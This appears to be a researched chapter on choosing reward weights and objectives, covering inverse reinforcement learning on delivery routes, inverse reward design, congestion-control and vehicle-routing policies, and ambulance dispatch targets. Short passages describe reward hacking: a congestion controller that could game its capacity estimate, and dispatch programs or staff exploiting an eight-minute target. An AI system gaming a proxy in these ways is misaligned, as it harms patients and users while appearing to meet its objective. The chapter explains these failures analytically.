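The share is another weight someone has to choose. Its effect depends on the unit of distance, because the formula makes a leg 2.7 times less likely for each extra unit.

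### Inverse reinforcement learning

Neither method described so far gives weights on named objectives, but Canoy and colleagues cite earlier work that uses linear programs to find a driver's weights on quantities such as time, distance and fuel. Inverse reinforcement learning extends this to sequential decisions, and infers a reward from the behaviour of someone who is presumably pursuing it.

A common version assumes that people usually, but not always, choose low-cost routes. In the parking example with λ at 5, Monday's two routes cost 200 and 210. If a 10-minute advantage makes a route 2.7 times as likely, the driver takes the lower-cost one 73% of the time. The program predicts the average number of awkward stops, compares it with the average on the real routes, and raises λ if the prediction is too high. It adjusts the weight on every other objective in the same way until the averages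 match.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart et al., 2008) used this approach on GPS records from Pittsburgh taxi drivers to learn weights for features such as road types and turns. Such weights can apply to streets that no driver in the data has used.

The approach did poorly in Amazon's competition. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues attribute this to how large the problem becomes when a program treats a tour as a sequence of decisions. Each state must record which stops remain, and 148 stops have more than 10⁴⁴ possible subsets.

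### What past routes can't settle

Many weights can explain the same routes. In their review *Inverse Optimization*, Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021) define the set of all parameters that make an observed decision optimal. A common choice from this set is the one nearest to a prior estimate. In the parking example, a prior estimate of 5 for λ stays at 5, and an estimate of 1 moves to 3, so the answer depends partly on the designer's prior estimate.

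Every λ in the range correctly predicts choices like those the driver has already made, so the uncertainty matters only for new kinds of choices. For example, a route of 180 minutes with 5 awkward stops ties with one of 150 minutes and 10 awkward stops when λ is 6. Because 6 is inside the range, the data don't determine which route the driver would prefer. More varied observations would narrow the range, but some weights can't be learned from any number of routes. If drivers must attempt every parcel, their routes contain no information about how much weight to give to refusing one.

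It is also unclear whose preferences the Amazon routes reflect. Drivers started from tours that Amazon's software had computed, and Amazon never released those tours. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how far their method recovers drivers' behaviour and how far it recovers Amazon's planning. The regular patterns in the zone labels make it plausible that the method recovers Amazon's planning. Planners at the transport company may also have kept copying their last plan, which would explain why the version of Learn-n-Route that predicted best gave about 70% of the weight to the most recent plan for the same weekday. If so, repeated use of a plan doesn't show that planners separately judged it to be good each time.

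Drivers also make mistakes and respond to incentives. A driver paid per parcel may leave the difficult customers until last, and a program built on the assumption that drivers have good judgment will learn that those customers matter less. Cook and colleagues examined 1,107 routes and found that drivers missed 647 delivery windows across 163,177 stops. When they made their best model respect the windows, its score worsened from 0.0199 to 0.0215, because the competition rewarded only similarity to the drivers.

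Amazon's quality ratings help somewhat, since a program can learn mainly from the better routes. *Probability estimation and structured output prediction for learning preferences* (2022) found that departures from the usual zone order were more common on lower-rated routes. The difference between medium and high ratings was small, though. One kind of departure made up 0.178% of moves on medium-rated routes and 0.168% on high-rated ones. Averaging over many drivers removes random mistakes but not the effects of habits or incentives they share.

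A company may also want to change what its drivers do. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) criticises the competition for leaving out the cost of the route, and gives an example in which the driver took 177 minutes and a similar planned route takes 174.5. That saves only 2.5 minutes, and the driver may have had a good reason for taking longer. A new aim, such as cutting emissions, is harder to handle, because past routes show how drivers behaved when nobody asked them to cut emissions. The company can still combine the learned costs with a separate emissions term, much as Learn-n-Route adds distance to past preferences, but someone has to choose the weight on emissions.

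### Treating the designer's weights as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) applies similar reasoning to the person who wrote the reward. It assumes that designers choose weights that work well in the situations they have in mind. The weights are then evidence of what the designer wants in those situations, but may be weak evidence in others.

Suppose an engineer tunes a delivery reward in a simulated city without toll roads and leaves the weight on tolls at zero. A policy that optimizes this reward in a city with toll roads will pay any toll to save a second. But the zero isn't evidence that tolls are harmless, because any weight would have produced the same routes in the simulator.

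The method expresses this as a probability:

P(chosen weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β × true return, in the training setting, of the policy that the chosen weights produce)

A high β means the designer reliably picks weights that work well. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible set of true weights. The true weight on tolls doesn't affect any return in the simulator, so its probabilities stay at their prior values. The probabilities for the weights on travel and lateness change because those quantities varied in the simulator.

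A cautious planner can then choose a route that does well under unfavourable but plausible weights. In the paper's main example, the designer's maps contain only dirt, grass and a target, and a new map adds lava. An agent that takes the reward literally may walk across the lava, while the cautious one goes around it.

The method can't correct weights that were already wrong in the training setting, since it assumes that they worked there. The planner may also be too cautious and avoid toll roads that the company would gladly pay for. Calculating the probabilities exactly requires comparing the chosen weights with all the others the designer could have picked, so in practice the program has to approximate them.

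### Asking people directly

A company can also learn about the weights through pairwise comparisons, in which a manager sees two outcomes and picks the better one. Each answer narrows the range of possible weights, as a driver's choice does, but the company can choose questions that address what the drivers' choices leave uncertain. In the ride-hailing example with policies A, B and C, the best policy changes only where the weight on waiting is 1/6 or 3/5. Asking whether the manager prefers B to C, and B to A, is therefore enough to choose a policy without finding the exact weight.

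In swing weighting, a manager compares improvements over each objective's whole range. The manager imagines a service with the worst value on every objective and picks the objective that would be most valuable to improve to its best value. That improvement gets 100 points, and the manager rates the others against it.

In the ride-hailing example, waits range from 1 to 8 minutes and pickups from 4 to 8. Suppose the manager gives 100 points to cutting the wait from 8 minutes to 1, and 60 to cutting the pickup from 8 minutes to 4. Dividing the points by the ranges gives 14.3 points per minute of waiting and 15 per minute of pickup, so the weight on waiting is 0.49 and policy B is best. An engineer who forgot to divide would use a weight of 100/160, or 0.625, and choose policy A.

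People often make a related mistake by judging how important an objective sounds and ignoring how much it can vary. If the company drops policy C, waits range only from 1 to 3 minutes and pickups from 5 to 8. The same preferences now imply about 29 points for waiting and 45 for pickups. A manager who still answers 100 and 60 because "waiting matters more" ends up with a weight of 0.71 on waiting, which again leads to policy A. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people adjust their weights too little when the ranges change. Showing the minutes in every question should help, and a few pairwise comparisons afterwards can reveal inconsistent answers.

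### Designing by trial and error

Most designers do none of this and instead adjust the weights until the policy looks right. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth et al., 2023) studies the effects of this approach. In its test problem, an agent on a small grid must eat as often as possible, but it can't eat while thirsty, and food and water are in different places. The designer sets a reward for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

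In computer experiments, a reward that worked well with one learning algorithm or set of training settings could work badly with another. The researchers then watched experienced practitioners design rewards for the same problem and found similar overfitting. A dispatch company that tunes its weights by hand and later changes its algorithm may therefore have to tune them again, even though its goals haven't changed.

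The practitioners also tended to rate each situation separately, by how good it seemed, while the algorithm maximises the total over time. For example, a designer might give 1 point for each step on which the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.7 for being only hungry, and −0.5 for being thirsty. The order looks sensible, but these values can give a higher total to an agent that never eats than to one that both eats and drinks. An agent that stays by the water and never eats earns 0.7 per step. One that walks between food and water might spend four steps in ten satisfied, three only hungry and three thirsty, for an average of 0.46.

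Ranking whole runs instead of single situations would expose this error. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani et al., 2025) measures how closely a reward's ranking of example behaviours agrees with a person's. In a small study of 11 practitioners, participants more often picked rewards that trained good policies when they could see this measure. The check takes little work and doesn't require anyone to know the true weights.

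## One policy trained for many weights: network congestion control and vehicle routing

A company that has found good weights may still need different ones for another customer or time of day. Training a new policy for every weight vector is slow. A preference-conditioned policy avoids this by taking the weights as an input and adjusting its behaviour to them. This suits internet traffic, where programs with very different needs share the same links.

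### What a sender has to balance

Congestion control is the rule a computer uses to adjust how fast it sends data over the internet, usually without knowing how much the route can carry. If the slowest link on the route carries 20 megabits per second (Mbps), sending at 15 Mbps leaves a quarter of the link's capacity unused. At 22 Mbps, the excess collects in a queue, and after one second each new packet waits an extra 100 milliseconds. Once the queue is full, the link drops about one packet in eleven.

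A file transfer should keep the link full, because only the finishing time matters. A video call needs less capacity, but delays make people talk over each other and lost packets spoil the picture.

Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, trained a controller called Aurora for a single trade-off. Its reward is

10 × throughput − 1,000 × latency − 2,000 × loss

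Throughput is measured in packets per second, latency (delay) in seconds, and loss as the share of packets lost. An extra 10 milliseconds of latency therefore lowers the reward as much as losing one packet per second of throughput. The training links carried 1.2 to 6 Mbps, or roughly 100 to 500 packets of ordinary size per second. One packet per second is 1% of the slowest link's capacity but 0.2% of the fastest's, so the same coefficients set a different trade-off between throughput and latency depending on the link's speed.

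### Weights as an input

In *Multi-Objective Congestion Control*, Ma, Tian and colleagues (2021) put throughput, latency and packet loss on a common scale from 0 to 1. They divide throughput by the link's capacity, divide the lowest possible latency by the measured latency, and subtract the share of lost packets from 1. The reward is the weighted sum of these three values, with weights that add up to 1.

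The table applies this to two ways of using the 20 Mbps link, assuming a minimum latency of 40 milliseconds. The weights, listed in the order throughput, latency and loss, are the ones the study uses for video streaming and video calls.

| Result of sending | Three measures | Streaming (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | Call (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 Mbps, 80 ms, 1% lost | 0.95, 0.50, 0.99 | 0.909 | 0.729 |
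| 16 Mbps, 44 ms, none lost | 0.80, 0.91, 1.00 | 0.831 | 0.875 |

The reward correctly favors the faster rate for streaming and the slower one for the call. But putting the objectives on a common scale doesn't ensure that the weights trade them off sensibly. Ma and colleagues cite a limit of 0.1% on packet loss for video conferencing. A loss of 1%, ten times that limit, lowers the call's reward by only 0.001, the same as using 0.25% less of the link's capacity. An engineer who reads a weight of 0.1 as "10% of the importance" would badly underestimate how large the weight on loss has to be.

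The policy is a neural network that receives the weights and a short history of network conditions, and raises or lowers the sending rate. During training, the reward uses the same weights, so the policy can learn which behaviour suits which weights.

Training on every possible weight vector is impossible, so Ma and colleagues used 36, which are all the combinations of multiples of 0.1 in which no weight is zero. They began with three, then cycled through all 36, moving each time to a neighbouring vector and training on it for a few steps. Similar weights usually need similar behaviour, so much of what the network learns for one vector carries over to the next. Training this way took 8.4 hours, compared with more than six days for training on each vector separately. A finer grid of 171 vectors took about five times as long as the grid of 36 and gave similar rewards.

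The system, called MOCC, streamed video at 4.4 Mbps, compared with 3.4 Mbps for the best of three conventional algorithms. In video calls, the average gap between packets was 3.0 milliseconds instead of 3.8. File transfers finished only 1.6% sooner.

The researchers also compared MOCC with ten separately trained versions of Aurora, using 100 weight vectors on ten simulated networks. MOCC earned higher rewards overall, even without further training for each vector. This is a fairer test than comparing MOCC with conventional algorithms, which were not designed to maximise these rewards.

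### Adapting to a new application

When a new application arrives, MOCC can use its trained policy immediately and then improve it. MOCC reached 99% of its best reward in 45 rounds of training (288 seconds), while Aurora needed 639 rounds (more than an hour).

Retraining can also make a policy worse at earlier applications. While Aurora adapted to the new application, its reward on the old one fell from 916 to 156. MOCC's reward on the old one fell by less than 5%, because at each training step it also trains on the weights of a randomly chosen earlier application.

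Training on live connections may create a loophole. A real link's capacity is unknown, so MOCC uses the highest throughput it has measured instead. A sender that never transmits at a high rate would then appear to use the whole link while also keeping latency low. Ma and colleagues report no such failure, and an early burst of fast sending would prevent it, but the reward alone would not.

One application's weights also affect the other senders on the link. When two MOCC senders with different weights shared a link, one got up to about twice the throughput of the other. A higher weight on throughput makes a sender more aggressive, so an application could gain by asking for more throughput than it needs.

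Ma and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the weights still takes expertise. *DeepCC* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) lets the application set targets instead, such as at least 10 Mbps with at most 100 milliseconds of delay and 1% loss. A controller compares these targets with current performance and keeps adjusting the weights it gives the trained policy. This resembles the multiplier in the ride-hailing study, except that changing the weights requires no new training. The system does not guarantee that targets will be met. It met them in up to 67.4% of cases, compared with 44.2% for the best alternative.

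### Building a coverage set one weight at a time

A regular grid like MOCC's may spend many training runs on weights that all lead to the same policy. An algorithm called linear support instead uses the policies found so far to choose the next weight. In the ride-hailing example with policies A, B and C, where w is the weight on waiting, it works as follows:

1. Train at w = 0, which gives C, and at w = 1, which gives A.
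2. Find the weight at which the two policies cost the same. This is 4/11, or about 0.36, where both cost 5.45.
3. Train there. This gives B, which costs only 4.27.
4. Find where B ties with its neighbours, at 1/6 with C and at 3/5 with A, and train at both. Neither run finds anything better, so the set is complete.

Only the ties need testing. Between two neighbouring ties, the cost of the best known policy is a straight line in w. The lowest achievable cost can only bend downwards as w changes, so the gap between the two costs is largest at one of the ties. If no policy improves on the known ones at either tie, none does in between.

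The argument depends on every training run finding the best policy for its weight. If the run at 4/11 had stalled at A or C, the algorithm would have stopped without finding B. Even when training succeeds, the set contains only policies that are best under some weighted sum, so D is missing.

*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* applies linear support to a simulated truck on a motorway, using one network for all weights. With three objectives, there can be many weights at which policies tie, so the program trains next at the one where it estimates the largest improvement. It bases this estimate on a combined policy that, in each situation, takes the action to which any policy learned so far gives the highest probability. Each training run uses either the new weights or weights from earlier rounds, with equal probability,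 so that the network continues to train on what it has already learned.

### Envelope Q-learning

Q-learning is a common algorithm that estimates the future return from each action in each state. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang et al., 2019) extends it to many weight vectors. Its network predicts a separate return for each objective and takes the weights as an input. To update a prediction for weights w, the algorithm does the following:

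1. It takes one recorded step, including the reward on each objective and the state that followed.
2. For that next state, it looks up the predicted returns for every action, under w and under a sample of other weight vectors.
3. It scores all these predictions with w and picks the best.
4. It adds the chosen returns, discounted, to the rewards from the recorded step, and moves the old prediction towards the result.

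Suppose a dispatcher's network takes the weight on waiting as an input. With a weight of 0.5, it predicts a 6-minute wait and a 5-minute pickup, and with 0.3, a 3-minute wait and a 5-minute pickup. The second prediction is better even under a weight of 0.5, so the algorithm uses it for the update at 0.5. Training therefore includes cross-evaluation, and what the network learns for one weight can immediately improve its behaviour at another. An overly optimistic prediction can spread in the same way.

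Because the records keep the objectives separate, the algorithm can also reuse each step with many different weights, which an ordinary learner that stored only the weighted sum could not do.

### Pareto set learning for vehicle routes

In vehicle routing, the weights often balance total distance against the length of the longest route. Suppose one plan gives two drivers 40 km each, and another gives them 60 km and 10 km. The second plan saves 10 km in total but makes the longest route 20 km longer. In a weighted sum, the second plan is better only if total distance has more than two-thirds of the weight.

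*Pareto Set Learning for Neural Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* (Lin et al., 2022) trains one neural network for all such weights. The network builds routes one stop at a time. Its encoder summarises the customers' locations, and its decoder chooses the next stop. Another small network sets the decoder's parameters from the objective weights, so each weight vector has its own rule for choosing stops.

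In each round of training, the method draws a random set of customers and random weights, builds several solutions, and scores them with those weights. It then makes the choices that led to better-than-average solutions more likely. After training, an operator can request solutions for a hundred weight vectors without starting a new search for each. The method also works with a weighted maximum instead of the weighted sum.

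*Rethinking Neural Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization via Neat Weight Embedding* (Chen et al., 2025) argues that many such methods still produce solutions far from optimal for individual weight vectors. Its network also uses the weights when encoding the customers, because the customers that matter most may depend on the objective. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2025) extends the original idea to general sequential decisions, with one network producing the policy parameters for each weight vector.

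### A good front can hide a disobedient policy

Researchers usually judge these methods by hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area of all outcomes that at least one policy matches or beats, up to a chosen worst point. If the worst point is a 10-minute wait and a 10-minute pickup, policies A, B and C together cover an area of 41, which falls to 26 without B.

Hypervolume ignores which weights produced which policy. A network that gave A when the manager asked for short pickups and C when the manager asked for short waits would still score 41. *GraphAllocBench* therefore adds two measures. The first is the share of the policy's solutions that are unbeaten, meaning they lie on the Pareto front of everything it produced. The second is an ordering score, which measures whether raising the weight on an objective improves that objective. It is a rank correlation rescaled to 0–1, so a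 score of about 0.5 presumably means no relation.

The 2025 Pareto set learning method had the highest hypervolume on most of the benchmark's problems. But on three problems with five objectives, only 9% to 22% of its solutions were non-dominated. For most weights on those problems, the operator would have done better with a solution the same network gives for different weights.

The conflict is clearest on a problem with 100 kinds of demand and 100 resources. The table compares three networks trained with the same algorithm. Two are graph networks, which use the links between demands and resources but differ in how they summarise them.

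| Network | Hypervolume (millions) | Unbeaten solutions | Ordering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9 | 13% | 0.82 |
| Graph, simple summary | 25.2 | 14% | 0.63 |
| Graph, learned summary | 33.7 | 15% | 0.54 |

The last network has more than four times the hypervolume of the first but hardly responds to the weights, so an operator who raised the weight on one demand could not count on that demand getting more.

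The truck study's results show a similar problem. The study tested the trained network with 50 weight vectors and scored each resulting policy with the weights used to produce it, for an average of −0.30. Choosing the best learned policy for each weight vector instead raised the average to 0.34. The network had therefore learned good policies but often didn't produce them for the weights they suited.

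A designer can work around this by running the policy at many weight inputs in the simulator and recording the outcome on each objective. Given a manager's weights, the program then picks the input whose recorded outcomes score best under those weights, even if that input is a different weight vector. This method needs no further training, but it works only as well as the simulator predicts real outcomes.

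### Offering a short menu of plans

When outcomes are recorded, the operator may not need to state weights and can instead choose from a list of plans. The list should be short, and the plans should differ noticeably.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Statistically Distinct Plans for Multi-Objective Task Assignment*, build such lists for robots that carry goods around a building. One objective is fast delivery, and another is keeping the robots out of a busy lobby. Evenly spaced weights tend to produce several nearly identical plans and leave gaps elsewhere. The researchers' algorithm chooses the weights as it goes:

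1. It finds a plan for each objective on its own, and simulates each plan on 20 random sequences of requests.
2. It takes the two neighbouring plans whose average costs differ most and tries the weights halfway between theirs.
3. It adds the new plan only if its results are clearly distinguishable from those of every plan already on the list.
4. It repeats the last two steps until it has used up its budget. If a midpoint produced nothing new, that gap gets a lower priority.

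In an example with two objectives, the algorithm starts with weights of 0 and 1, then adds 0.5. The results differ more between 0 and 0.5 than between 0.5 and 1, so it next tries 0.25. Those results overlap too much with the results at 0, so it tries 0.375, which is different enough to keep.

In one experiment with four robots and 100 deliveries, the algorithm tried ten weights and kept nine plans. The average chance of mistaking one plan's results for another's was 5%, compared with 28% for evenly spaced weights. The largest gap between plans was also smaller, at 0.25 instead of 0.37 with the objectives rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

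The test for distinct plans compares the spread of results over single simulated periods. If results vary by 10% from day to day, the test will treat two plans whose averages differ by 1% as the same and drop one from the list. That is reasonable for an operator who wants visibly different options, but a 1% saving in annual costs may still be worth having.

The menu also omits some weights, such as the penalty for missing a delivery deadline. Every plan on it counts a late delivery as the same large fixed amount of time, whatever the weights on the objectives, so the operator can't choose a different penalty.

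### When the right weights are not enough

Varying the weights can reveal a faulty reward without fixing it. The truck study expresses every part of the reward in euros: €50 an hour for the driver, €0.50 per kilowatt-hour of electricity, €4.41 for completing a 3 km trip and a €1,000 penalty for a collision. The first objective combines the trip payment with the collision penalty, and the other two are driver cost and energy cost. With equal weights, the objectives add up to the actual amount of money, and doubling the energy weight adapts the reward to a region where electricity costs twice as much.

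The study then plots driver cost against energy cost and lists the policies on the Pareto front. The table shows three of the 22 in medium traffic, each tested on five trips.

| Average speed | Trips completed | Energy cost | Driver cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m/s | 0 of 5 | €0.12 | €2.78 | €2.90 |
| 20.8 m/s | 5 of 5 | €1.94 | €1.96 | €3.90 |
| 22.1 m/s | 5 of 5 | €2.16 | €1.85 | €4.01 |

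The first truck crawls along the motorway and never arrives. It has the lowest total cost because the simulation ends after 200 steps, or about 200 seconds, which caps the driver's cost at about €2.78. Including the €4.41 payment makes the second truck better at equal weights. But crawling still scores higher if the first objective has less than about 10% of the weight and the other two share the rest equally. Discounting raises that threshold because the payment comes at the end. Only half of the 22 policies completed all five trips.

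The list also excludes every policy that had a collision, because an early crash keeps driver and energy costs low. This exclusion is sensible, but five trips are too few to establish that a policy is safe. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten would have a 59% chance of completing five trips without a collision.

Weights that were rare in training are another risk. *GraphAllocBench* draws its training weights evenly from all vectors that sum to 1. With two objectives, one has more than 80% of the weight in 40% of draws. This share falls to 12% with three objectives and 0.8% with five, so the network has had little training for a manager who wants to put one of five objectives far above the rest. MOCC's file transfers used a weight of 1 on throughput, although no weight in its training grid exceeded 0.8. They still worked, but showed the smallest gain of the three applications.

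Operating conditions can change as well as the weights. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Teoh et al., 2025) tested current algorithms on varied versions of their environments and found that they generalised poorly. A dispatch policy trained on ordinary weekdays might follow the weights well on those days but poorly in a snowstorm, when managers are most likely to change them.

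Changing the weights can't make up for an objective missing from the reward. Jay and colleagues note that a slow but steady connection suits some services better than a faster one that fluctuates. MOCC's reward contains throughput, latency and loss, but no measure of fluctuation, so no choice of the three weights can directly favor steadiness. Adding a fourth objective would mean changing the neural network's input and retraining the network.

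## Ambulance dispatch: response-time targets and survival

Ambulance services exist to save lives, but most judge themselves by response time, usually measured from the emergency call to the crew's arrival. Response times are easy to record, while survival also depends on the patient's condition and the treatment. *Optimization-based Operation of an Ambulance Fleet* (Guigues, Kleywegt and Nascimento, 2022) describes how services often pool all their calls and check whether 80% or 90% got a response within a set limit. Perhaps the most common target is to reach 90% of urgent calls within eight minutes, according to *Ambulance Location for Maximum Survival* (Erkut, Ingolfsson and Erdoğan, 2007). The British standard at the time was 75% within eight minutes.

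A planner who maximises this share in effect earns one point for each call reached in time and nothing for the rest. A crew that takes 7 minutes 59 seconds earns the same point as one that takes three minutes, but a crew that takes 8 minutes 1 second earns nothing. As with the limit on late requests in ride-hailing, a late call scores the same whether the crew takes nine minutes or forty.

### Three plans and a survival curve

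Erkut and colleagues take the real aim to be saving as many patients as possible. They review four published curves that link response time to survival after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. Only one of them, fitted to data from Ontario, depends on response time alone:

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.679 + 0.262t))

Here t is the response time in minutes and s(t) is the chance of leaving hospital alive. s(t) is 34% for an instant response, 15% at four minutes, 5.9% at eight and 3.6% at ten. It falls by only about 0.05 percentage points between response times of 7:59 and 8:01. The first minute of delay lowers it by 5.6 percentage points and the ninth by 1.3.

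Suppose two people have cardiac arrests and the service can choose among three plans.

| Plan | Response times | Reached within 8 min | Average time | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.9 and 7.9 min | 2 | 7.9 min | 0.12 |
| B | 3 and 8.5 min | 1 | 5.75 min | 0.24 |
| C | 3 and 15 min | 1 | 9 min | 0.20 |

Plan A reaches both patients within the target time but saves half as many patients on average as plan B. Plan B reaches one patient in three minutes, which raises that patient's chance of survival from 6% to 19%. The other patient waits 36 seconds longer than under plan A, which lowers that patient's chance by less than one percentage point.

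The ranking of plans A and B doesn't depend on this curve. *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty* (Lin, Long and Nguyen, 2026) uses a curve from Amsterdam that starts much higher, with 49% survival if resuscitation is immediate and 22% if it starts after four minutes. If resuscitation starts when the crew arrives, plan A saves 0.16 patients on that curve and plan B saves 0.35.

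B has the shortest average response time and saves the most patients, but C has the longest average and still saves more patients than A. Lengthening a wait from 8.5 to 15 minutes adds a lot to the average but lowers survival by only about four percentage points, because the chance of survival is already low at 8.5 minutes.

Plan C also leaves one patient with a 1% chance of survival, which a service might find unacceptable even if more patients are expected to survive overall. Maximising survivors favours dense districts, where one ambulance can be close to many people. Common North American standards allow 9 minutes in cities, 15 in rural areas and 30 in wilderness, so the people who set them decided against equal access. Expected survival is a better proxy than the eight-minute target, but it doesn't account for fairness between places.

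The curve also covers only one kind of emergency. In Calgary in 2004, chest pain, cardiac arrest and other heart problems made up 17.4% of top-priority calls. Guigues and colleagues note that the link between response time and survival varies greatly between emergencies and is sometimes hard to detect. *Response time effectiveness* (2002), a study of a county with 620,000 people, found little evidence that shortening the required response time would improve survival unless the new limit was under five minutes.

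That finding is compatible with the Ontario curve. Cutting the response time from nine minutes to eight would raise survival from 4.6% to 5.9%, but a study would need nearly 5,000 cardiac arrests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, so a study of one county's records could easily miss it.

### Choosing where to put the stations

Erkut and colleagues tested how many patients a planner loses by optimising the wrong measure. They used data from Edmonton, Canada, with 180 demand points and 16 possible station sites. For each number of stations from 1 to 16, they computed the sites that would maximise the number of calls reached within the limit, minimise the average distance, or maximise expected survivors. They estimated survival with a curve based on the delays before resuscitation and defibrillation, averaged over simulated cases. They then scored every plan by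 expected survivors.

Plans that maximised the number of calls within the time limit saved up to 7.7% fewer patients than the best plans, and those that minimised average distance saved up to 23.5% fewer. When the objective was calls within the limit, adding a ninth station lowered survival. Erkut and colleagues explain that this can happen when the program moves stations to bring distant calls just inside the limit, where few patients survive. With 13 stations, every call was within the limit, so a fourteenth could not improve the objective.

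The best sites stayed the same when the researchers tried a higher and a lower survival curve. But the lower curve was exactly half the higher one, and halving everyone's chance of survival, like rescaling a reward, can't change which plan saves the most people. So only the comparison with their original curve tested whether the best sites depend on the choice of curve.

The absolute numbers may also be unreliable. The estimate that a tenth station would save 15 more lives a year applies the cardiac-arrest survival curve to every top-priority call.

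### Why uncertainty makes the target less harmful

The comparison above assumes that planners know travel times exactly. Suppose instead that each ambulance may arrive up to two minutes earlier or later than predicted, with every time in that range equally likely. An ambulance predicted to take 7.9 minutes has a 52.5% chance of meeting the eight-minute limit, one predicted to take 8.5 minutes has a 37.5% chance, and one predicted to take three minutes is certain to meet it. Plan A now meets the target 1.05 times on average and plan B 1.375 times, so B scores better on the target as well as on survival.

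Uncertain travel times turn the target's sharp cut-off into a gradual slope, which looks more like a survival curve. When Erkut and colleagues included this uncertainty, the largest loss from using the target fell from 7.7% to 5.3%, and the average loss was 0.9%. The next table gives their expected number of survivors for six ambulances, each busy 30% of the time, again with the cardiac-arrest curve applied to all urgent calls.

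| Objective used for planning | Ignoring both uncertainties | Allowing for uncertain travel times and busy ambulances |
|---|---|---|
| Average response time | 697 | 745 |
| Calls within the limit | 762 | 809 |
| Survival | 809 | 809 |

A planner who keeps the target can therefore avoid much of the harm by modelling travel times realistically. The figures for average response time may be too pessimistic, because the method used for the 745 does not always find the lowest average.

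In a planning model of Hanover County, Virginia, placing ambulances to maximise the number of calls reached within seven or eight minutes also maximised survival. Limits of nine and ten minutes gave more equal outcomes and improved survival in rural areas.

Hanover County measures its emergency medical response against a nine-minute limit. *Hanover County Improves Its Response to Emergency Medical 911 Patients* reports that adding quick-response vehicles allowed the county to reach another 4.9% of high-priority patients within that limit. Response times fell for all patients, so the improvement was not confined to calls that moved under nine minutes. But the benefit to survival is inferred from the faster times.

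### False records and wasted vehicles in England

People can meet a target by changing the records instead of the service. In England in the early 2000s, the eight-minute target counted towards each ambulance service's published rating, and managers of services that did badly could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that inspectors found "corrected" response times in about a third of services. In some services, the number of calls fell gradually as response times got longer, as expected. In others, it spiked at eight minutes, which strongly suggested that staff had changed times between eight and nine minutes to fall within the limit.

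Services also started the clock at different moments, and the share of calls they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%. A service could therefore improve its figures by changing when it started the clock or which calls it classed as life-threatening.

A spike alone doesn't prove that anyone falsified a record, because crews who hurry to beat the limit also move some response times from just above eight minutes to just below it. Comparing the records with satellite tracking of the vehicles would help distinguish these explanations.

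An audit can expose misreporting, which doesn't change how long patients wait. But the target also led English services to change how they dispatched vehicles, and an audit can't find that because the records are accurate. Dispatchers sent vehicles before they knew what was wrong, or sent several to one patient and recalled those that would not arrive first. They also sent cars and motorbikes that counted as a response but couldn't take anyone to hospital. NHS England estimated in 2017 that one in four patients who needed hospital treatment had a "hidden wait" for an ambulance after the target had been met. These practices are reward hacking because they tie up vehicles that other patients need.

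NHS England tried to fix this with the Ambulance Response Programme. In trials that began in 2015, call handlers got up to four minutes, instead of one, to assess all but the most urgent calls before the response-time clock started. Three services then tested new call categories from 2016. University of Sheffield researchers monitored more than 14 million calls, and NHS England reported that they had found no safety problems. This finding is reassuring, but the services were not a random sample, and it doesn't show that more patients survived.

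England adopted the new standards in 2017.

| Category | Average response | 90% of calls within |
|---|---|---|
| 1, life-threatening | 7 min | 15 min |
| 2, emergency | 18 min | 40 min |
| 3, urgent | none | 2 hours |
| 4, less urgent | none | 3 hours |

When a category 2 patient needs to go to hospital, only a vehicle that can carry them stops the clock. This removes the reason to send a motorbike first. In category 1, the first responder still stops the clock, which makes sense when a patient needs a defibrillator immediately.

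Every minute saved improves the averages, so reaching a patient in three minutes counts for more than reaching one in 7.9. Of the three plans above, only B would meet a seven-minute average. C would miss it by more than A would, even though C saves more patients than A. The 90% standards are still thresholds, but much longer ones. In 2023, when services were far from meeting the 18-minute average for category 2, NHS England set an interim goal of 30 minutes.

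### What a dispatch program would exploit

A dispatch program can exploit a response-time threshold even if it can't alter the recorded arrival times. Suppose ambulance A is four minutes from a patient and ambulance B is five minutes away. While the crew is busy with that patient, a second call may come from a village three minutes from A and ten from B. Sending B to the patient adds a minute to the first response but saves seven on the second if the village calls.

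Whether this is worthwhile depends on the objective:

- To minimise average response time, the program should do it if the chance of a call from the village is above one in seven, or 14%.
- To maximise survival on the Ontario curve, it should do it if the chance is above 20%.
- To maximise calls within eight minutes, it should do it for any chance at all, because four minutes and five minutes earn the same credit.

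A response-time target in effect gives zero weight to time saved within the limit, and the theorems on omitted objectives explain why an optimiser gives up that time so readily. Jagtenberg, Bhulai and van der Mei found a large effect of this kind in *Dynamic ambulance dispatching* (2017). In a simulation of a Dutch region, their rule for choosing ambulances cut the share of late arrivals by 18% compared with sending the closest free one, but it raised the average response time by 37%. This happened without any falsification, because the program did what its objective rewarded. Jagtenberg and colleagues don't claim that their rule is preferable in practice.

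### Learning to minimise the average

*Optimal Dispatch in Emergency Service System via Reinforcement Learning* (Hua and Zaman, 2020) uses the response time itself as the penalty, rather than a threshold. The state is the location of the call and which ambulances are free, and the action is which free ambulance to send. The aim is to minimize the long-run average response time.

The program learns to estimate how much each combination of busy and free ambulances will add to future response times. When a call comes in, it takes the response time of each available ambulance, adds the estimate for the combination that would result from sending it, and sends the ambulance with the lowest total. It may therefore hold back the closest ambulance if sending it would leave a busy area uncovered.

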